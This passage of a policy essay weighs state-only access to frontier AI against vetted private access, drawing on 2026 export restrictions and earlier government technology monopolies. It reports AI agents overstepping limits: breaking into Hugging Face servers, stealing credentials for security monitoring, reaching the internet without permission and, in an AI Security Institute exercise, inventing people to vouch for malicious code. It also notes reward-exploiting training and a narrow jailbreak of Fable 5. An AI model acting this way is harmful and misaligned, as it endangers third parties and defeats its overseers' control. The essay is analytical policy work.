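The security argument is that a dangerous model is worth stealing and that states protect secrets better than companies do. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have security-cleared staff, isolated networks and long experience with foreign spies, whereas a technology company hires quickly and connects its systems to the internet. But governments have had thefts and leaks too, and the incidents of 2026 raise the further problem that the model itself may breach security.

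Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face. About two months before the break-in, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving one another messages on an improvised board. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI found that training may have encouraged this behaviour, because agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment.

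The model most responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. A ban on private customers would have made no difference, because the danger arose during development, when only OpenAI's own staff and machines had access to it.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar accident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

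The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' safeguards and given the agents internet access. It admits that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also made the task look impossible by permitted means. These are ordinary errors for a capable organisation under time pressure, and I see no reason to expect a national AI project to avoid them. They may also become more harmful. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

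Defenders of the security argument can fairly answer that the institute is a research body and that a weapons laboratory would never have connected the agents to the internet. Isolation does help, but companies can adopt it too. In October OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A law could require such measures of every frontier developer without transferring any model to the state.

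A state project could add a source of accidents. In one case at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, the models broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a person familiar with such cases who blamed them partly on companies not having fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A project that joined agencies, contractors and several AI companies would need many more of these agreements.

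### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument is that decisions that could endanger everyone should rest with people the public can remove. AI executives answer to boards and investors, so elected governments should make those decisions, whether or not they are more competent. Events in 2026 give this argument some support. In June, a few employees at OpenAI decided that a worrying evaluation could go on, and the people at Hugging Face who bore the consequences had no say. Anthropic decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to keep going.

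This argument is about who should make the rules, but state-only access restricts who can use the model. After open debate, a legislature could license hospitals and security firms to use a frontier model. That would be as democratic as reserving it for the NSA, and perhaps easier for voters to check. State-only access ordered by the executive without a vote could be less democratic than either. Nationality also complicates the argument, because people everywhere rely on the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI studied, and most of them can't vote in American elections.

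A legislature might examine the evidence and still choose state-only access, as a supporter could point out. That choice would be legitimate, but the legislature would need a reason for it, and the legitimacy argument cannot provide one.

### When governments should come before vetted users

The case for state-only access therefore depends mostly on misuse, and it favours governments over vetted users only under four fairly demanding conditions. The harm from a single misuse has to be so large, or so hard to reverse, that even a small failure rate among vetted users would be unacceptable. Government users, including agencies' contractors, have to be less likely than vetted private users to misuse the model or lose control of it, even allowing for the agencies' own temptations to abuse it. The rule has to cover the developer's internal models, since the worst accidents of 2026 involved them.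 And equivalent models have to stay out of other hands for long enough that the benefits of the restriction outweigh its drawbacks.

The case for state-only access also depends on defenders being able to protect themselves without the model. This is nearly true in cryptography. A bank can replace an old cipher without knowing how to break it, so a warning and a new public standard may be enough. It is much less true of ordinary software. If only the state could use a model like Mythos to look for flaws, agencies would have to search the private code of banks, hospitals and water companies themselves, or leave much of it unexamined.

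## What happened when the United States restricted access in 2026?

In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it never reserved any of these models for its own agencies. Private companies were among the first to benefit when officials relaxed a restriction, and during the strictest one some government analysts lost access to a model along with everyone else. These events are good evidence of how fast a state can restrict a hosted model and how well it can choose the users, but much weaker evidence about state-only access.

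| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | A small group that Anthropic chose, soon about 40 organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | No immediate change |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); a few vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models | No customers at all |
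| 26 June | The department exempts a list of organisations | More than 100 US institutions (Mythos 5 only) |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies that the government had approved |
| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls | The public from 1 July (Fable 5); still selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | The public |
| 4 August | The White House shows companies its review framework | Officials first, for future models whose developers take part |

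### Anthropic's own restriction

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos before any official did. It feared that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, so it gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports.

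About 40 organisations had access by 19 April, though Anthropic had named only 12 of them. At this stage even a federal agency needed an arrangement with Anthropic. The NSA was one of the unnamed organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after a contract dispute. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access, although it had an obvious use for the model because it helps to protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants.

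Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. If they were right, adding users might have slowed service for existing ones, including the NSA. Anthropic's spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), replied that "compute is not a constraint".

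This objection was a request, not backed by a licence or court order, and it only delayed the expansion. After weeks of work with government and industry, Anthropic enlarged the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 was the administration's attempt to set up a regular procedure for reviewing models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that an earlier draft asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead, and the final version cut this to 30. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order would strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United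 States ahead in AI.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. If the developer then gives officials their 30 days of early access, the text published in the Federal Register subjects that access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of dishonest insiders.

A developer can decline all of this because the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer doesn't take part, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the dangers.

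Officials had until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews, so it did not yet exist when the next models arrived. On 5 June the President signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their professionals. But a week later, the Commerce Department took a step that reduced the NSA's access to such models.

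### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and had the government's approval to release it (Reuters, in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item or counted giving someone access to one as an export. The law firm doubts that existing law allows this. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties,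 and the letter applied "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees because of a long-standing concept in American export law, the "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an employee from France, the law treats this as an export to France. Once the department had decided that using the models was an export, Anthropic needed a licence for its foreign engineers, including those in its American offices, though the letter did not restrict Americans.

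Although the government had restricted only one class of users, Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. The order took effect at once, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer account usually belongs to a person with an email address and a bank card, or to a company with staff of many nationalities, and neither kind of account shows a user's citizenship. A rule reserving a model for officials would be easier to apply, since agencies know whom they employ.

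### Two accounts of the danger

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but it gave few details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic saw this as a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, for Fable 5. The company warned that requiring everyone to recall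 models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Over the next two weeks Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little. An official could still reasonably worry that a first breach within three days might lead to worse ones, because the underlying model was so capable.

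Sacks, however, alleged that when officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the jailbreak, Amodei said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

The White House also acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos 5, according to a person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). This would have had little to do with Amazon's findings. If a partner had passed Mythos 5 to China, stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would not have helped, and Anthropic would have needed to choose its partners more carefully.

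In an open letter on 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in statute, transparent and based on technical facts, but said this action did not follow such a process.

### Whether agencies kept access

Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people who spoke to Defense One. Officials told some of the agency's analysts that their access would end. One source said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote online that the agency's red teams, which break into its own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

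Meanwhile, Cisco and the chief technology officer of Dragos confirmed that the two companies still had Mythos Preview, the April version, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it didn't apply to the older model. For two weeks, Cisco certainly had some form of Mythos, while accounts of what the NSA still had don't quite agree.

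No source suggests that the government meant to cut off its own analysts. The letter restricted access by foreign nationals, and American officials could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 if Anthropic had kept it running for them. But they depended on a service that Anthropic hosted, and Anthropic switched it off. Under a state-only regime, the government would have to prevent this by holding its own copy of the weights or by requiring the developer to keep a separate service running for agencies.

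### The exemptions and the settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The department had treated every foreigner as a risk two weeks earlier, but it now accepted that approved employers could vouch for their own staff of any nationality.

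The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so this safer version remained unavailable to everyone while the model without most of the safeguards was back in use at more than 100 institutions. Officials may have trusted a short list of users more than they trusted safeguards. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the requirements, and that the remaining ones stayed in force "until further notice".

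Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He publicly explained that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. On the same day, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

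Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give designated agencies early access to both the model and its safeguards, and to have its engineers work alongside the government's testers. It also promised to share its reports on hostile activity with officials before publishing them, and to set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. The restriction lasted two weeks, but it left the government with lasting access to future models and to some of Anthropic's compute.

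Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

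### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

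OpenAI acted on a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order backed by penalties. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was complying because this seemed the quickest way to a broad release. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, since it keeps "the best tools" from users, developers and cyber defenders. Altman wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

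The preview covered three models. The strongest, Sol, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, so officials who worried about Mythos had reason to worry about Sol. But the limit also applied to Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public. OpenAI also reported that Terra's hacking skills improved markedly when it had more time to reason. Even so, a strict test of dangerous capability might well have allowed Terra's release.

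CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer the agency's questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released all three models to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* on the release quoted a White House official who disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies.

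The official was legally correct, because the executive order rules out compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this doesn't matter, because OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market and every later request carried an implicit threat. OpenAI's own explanation, that it thinks the process is bad but went along with it to release its product sooner, fits this reading fairly well, because a company would behave in much the same way under a licence.

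### The charge of a political motive

Many observers suspected that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and several of his advisers had publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes both Ball and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who instead blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous its product was. Girnus wrote that a government eventually believes a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release".

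An administration official answered that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports this answer. OpenAI was on far better terms with the government, but officials still held back its model once it was comparable to Mythos Preview.

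The difference in treatment is harder to explain by capability alone. One company got a month of meetings and a polite request, while the other got a letter on a Friday evening that barred its own engineers from their work. Sacks's allegation that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak would explain this if it is true, and so would bad feeling left over from February. The Center for American Progress, which is strongly critical of the administration, concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way. The decision to act can therefore be explained without retaliation, though retaliation may help explain the way the government acted.

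### Choosing the users

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order had called for. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that it would also give the White House control over which companies got new models. Another source said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) includes the report and an official's denial that the White House approves releases at all.

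If those sources were right, the government had gone beyond the order, which describes choosing partners in collaboration with developers. Anthropic chose the users of Mythos in April, but by July a developer might have had to submit its list of users for approval. Most users were still companies, so the arrangement was much closer to licensing bodies to use the systems than to state-only access.

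On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which performed almost as well as the restricted American models and beat them on at least one independent test. Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called it "concerning". He had defended the action against Anthropic a month earlier, but now warned that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down".

### The August framework

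Officials finished the framework by the deadline, and on 4 August they went through it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to take part, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The government did not publish the framework, although the order classifies the test and its threshold but not the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

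Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. A covered frontier model must be closed rather than open-weight, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It explicitly does not restrict open-weight models once they are released, which leaves the same gap as Microsoft's plan.

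During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who used it, while officials from several parts of the administration reviewed it. The framework would also limit employees' access, though it isn't clear whether this means the government's employees or the developer's. If it includes the developer's, for up to a month officials might have freer use of a new model than most of the people who built it. That would be the closest any of these measures comes to state-only access, though it would be voluntary and temporary.

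Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models is more useful, since early versions can change a lot before customers see them. But this approach leaves out research models that a company never intends to sell, like the one most responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

Smaller developers had no such briefing, and some in the industry feared that these developers would stay out of a scheme they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Administration officials had also told companies there would be a public event about the framework later in August. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The text was still secret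 on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing a model with foreign governments.

This secrecy makes it hard to judge how the framework has affected the models released since September. The executive order doesn't require anyone to announce that a review is under way, so customers may be unable to tell whether a model spent 30 days with the government. The way a model is released also reveals little. OpenAI's plan to restrict the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of testers could reflect a request from officials, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview in much the same way in April, before the order and the framework existed.

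## What did earlier government monopolies on technology cost?

The American restrictions of 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short to show what a lasting restriction would cost. The US government has restricted other technologies for much longer. It kept nuclear energy, precise satellite navigation and certain methods of breaking into computers largely to itself, and it tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Nobody has a reliable figure for what any of these policies cost, but the estimates and their flaws are useful for judging a similar policy on AI.

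### Nuclear energy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Nobody else could own a plant that produced these materials, except research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon in a reasonable time. Private companies could run the Commission's plants, but only as contractors.

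Researchers and doctors could still get the material in amounts too small for a bomb, and the Act required the Commission to supply enough for "widespread independent research". But before the Commission could license a commercial use, it had to send the President a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President passed the report to Congress, and the Commission had to wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving it.

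The Act's secrecy rule was broader still, covering all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because it was secret from the moment somebody thought of it. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

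Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to keep the bomb from other states and stop anyone from diverting nuclear material. Secrecy did little to delay the main rival, the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 with help from spies inside the wartime American project. Britain, which had contributed scientists to that project, lost access to American work under the Act but tested its own bomb in 1952. The controls on material were more successful, since no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

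The monopoly ended in two steps. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and operate reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* connects this change to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, which left the United States with no monopoly on atomic power to protect. Ten years later, Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called state ownership of the fuel "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". In the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), Congress gave up that ownership but expressly preserved the Commission's power to regulate the material and the plants. If licensing could keep plutonium out of the wrong hands after 1964, state ownership may not have been needed for that purpose before.

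The harm to civilian industry is unknown and was probably modest at first. Companies could not have done much with more freedom in 1946, because reactor designs were unproven and the government's plants made the only enriched uranium. State ownership didn't obviously slow the development of nuclear power, either. Britain's state-owned Calder Hall station began supplying the public grid in 1956, a year before the first large American civilian station opened at Shippingport.

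Congress wrote into the 1946 Atomic Energy Act that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined" and that any law on the subject would need revision. But it set no date for the government's monopoly to end, and it did not allow private ownership of nuclear fuel for another 18 years.

### Satellite navigation

The Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for military use. Its satellites broadcast precise time signals that a receiver uses to work out its location. *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) describes two grades of service, a precise one for the US armed forces, federal agencies and selected allies, and an ordinary one for civilians. From 1990 the military also made the civilian signal less accurate so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons, a practice called Selective Availability.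 Everyone could use GPS, but only approved users got its full accuracy, much as the public can now use Claude Fable 5 without its full hacking ability.

Blurring the civilian GPS signal soon inconvenienced the government itself. American forces had too few military receivers in the Gulf War of 1991, so many soldiers carried civilian ones, and the Pentagon switched the blurring off until the war was over. Later in the decade, while the Pentagon was again blurring the signal, the Coast Guard spent public money broadcasting corrections from stations on land, which removed most of the error for nearby ships.

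President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals from midnight on 1 May 2000 (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). He had promised in 1996 to end it by 2006, with annual reviews from 2000. Civilians could now find their position up to ten times more accurately, and an emergency crew could tell which side of a highway to go to. The Secretary of Defense had recommended the change. According to threat assessments, it would have minimal impact on national security, and the military had shown that it could deny the signal to a particular region instead. In 2007 the government made the change permanent by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal, according to *Selective Availability*.

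At the time, officials expected strong but not extraordinary growth in the GPS market. A White House fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), counted more than 4 million users and predicted that the market would double in three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that GPS was worth about $1.4 trillion to the United States between 1984 and 2017 (range: $903 billion to $1.8 trillion). About 90 percent of this came after 2010, which works out to roughly $150 billion a year. Sales and economic benefits are different measures, but the later benefits were still far larger than the market officials had predicted.

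O'Connor and colleagues compared GPS with the older systems it replaced, not with a less accurate GPS, so the $1.4 trillion does not measure the cost of blurring the signal. About half of the total comes from telecommunications, where companies use the satellites' clocks to synchronise their networks. Phone location services and vehicle fleet management, which depend more directly on knowing where things are, account for about $541 billion. Even there, companies might have recovered much of the accuracy with corrections from the ground. The ten years of blurring probably cost a small fraction of the total, since cheap receivers and fast mobile networks mostly came later. Keeping the policy until 2017 would have cost much more, and nobody in 2000 could have calculated how much, because most of the products that benefited did not exist yet.

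People who have reorganised their work around a technology can lose more when it is taken away than they ever gained from it. O'Connor and colleagues also estimate that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. Shipping gained almost nothing from GPS compared with Loran, an earlier radio navigation system, so their table lists the historical benefit to shipping as "negligible". Yet an outage would now disrupt ports and endanger people in small boats, because the government switched Loran off once everyone had GPS. A government that waited several years to restrict a widely used AI model would face the same problem.

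### Encryption

For most of the 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies generally needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says the export controls were intended to delay the spread of encryption that US intelligence agencies could not break, and to let officials learn about commercial products and influence their design.

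From 1992, companies could export mass-market software more easily if its encryption keys were at most 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possible keys. The Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days using a network of about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then did it in the same time with one $83,000 computer. Banks and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get permission to use stronger encryption, so the policy included an early form of trusted access.

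The controls applied only to exports, but they weakened security inside the United States too. Making and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often sold the weaker version to everyone. Netscape offered Americans a boxed copy of its web browser with strong encryption, but far more of them used the version they could download, which had to meet the export limit. Even the FBI told the committee that the controls may have slowed the sale of encryption at home. The controls also caused delays. One American company had been waiting more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it approval would be routine.

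Some of the damage appeared long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Most estimates of lost sales came from the industry that wanted the controls lifted, and they varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited known losses of $160 million for 1993, while the Business Software Alliance estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The best-known figure came from a study for the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. The newspaper brief *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996) reported it as a loss of up to 30 percent of the $200 billion in computer systems that American companies expected to sell in 2000. The study's full range was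 $30 billion to $60 billion, which included the price of whole computer systems whose buyers might go elsewhere if they couldn't get good encryption. Its estimate for encryption products alone was $3 billion to $6 billion.

The National Research Council explains why such numbers are so uncertain. A foreign customer may reject an American product because of its weak encryption, its price or both, and may never tell the seller why. Other customers don't ask American companies to bid. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market "to within a factor of more than 100".

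The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, later estimated that the White House's encryption strategy would cost at least $35 billion over five years, according to a newspaper account relayed by Gillogly (1998) in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*. The study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reported the upper estimate of $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also introduced key escrow, under which an approved body keeps a spare copy of users' keys for the authorities.

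Lost sales also overstate what a country loses. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* points out that the economy loses only the gain from trade, which is usually a fraction of the lost sales, since the people and money involved can produce something else. But sales figures leave out the weaker security of everyone who used the export version, which may have been the more serious loss.

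The National Research Council's committee concluded that the export controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and very few foreign companies offered ordinary software with good encryption built in. But major powers designed their own codes, and one security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee decided that the controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge, and that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The 13 of its 16 members who had clearance to see classified material judged that the public could debate the policy properly without it. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export most mass-market encryption after a single review.

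### The NSA's secret software flaws

No law reserves knowledge of software flaws for the government, so the NSA can have a monopoly on a flaw only while nobody else finds it and the agency tells nobody, including the company that could fix it.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and it could take over a machine without its user doing anything. Former employees told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. They described it as an exceptionally productive source of foreign intelligence, though outsiders cannot measure the value of that intelligence.

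The monopoly failed because the NSA's tools were stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising a collection of them in 2016. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the agency warned it, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated worldwide losses at $4 billion.

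NotPetya followed in June and was worse. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread far beyond Ukraine and halted work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time, confirmed an estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

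The NSA is only partly responsible for this. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it reached machines that had the fix. But if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, Windows users would have had years rather than weeks to update their machines.

The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which began in secret in about 2010, to decide which flaws to report. The White House published its rules in November 2017, after the two attacks. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies weighs a flaw's value for spying or police work against how many people use the affected product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. The board can tell the product's maker, keep the flaw secret, or take a middle course, such as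 advising people how to protect themselves without revealing it. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA provides the secretariat, despite its mixed motives. Some flaws escape review because the government has promised a supplier or foreign partner not to disclose them.

According to the first public figures, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. The number it withheld is still secret, so nobody outside can judge how often the board favours disclosure. The process was designed for a modest flow of cases. If agencies alone had a model that could find flaws by the hundred, they would need a much faster way to decide which ones to disclose.

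### Which case AI most resembles

The table compares the four technologies with frontier AI on the features that most affect how long a monopoly can last and how much it costs.

| Technology | Scarce physical ingredient | Cost of making a copy | Civilian use | Who led the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy in 1946 | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Very high | Narrow at first | The US government |
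| GPS in 2000 | Satellites | Very high | Broad, and about to grow enormously | The US military built the system; companies found most of the uses |
| Encryption in the 1990s | None | Almost nothing | Broad | Agencies, universities and companies |
| Secret software flaws | None | Almost nothing | Narrow; mostly testing defences | Agencies and private researchers |
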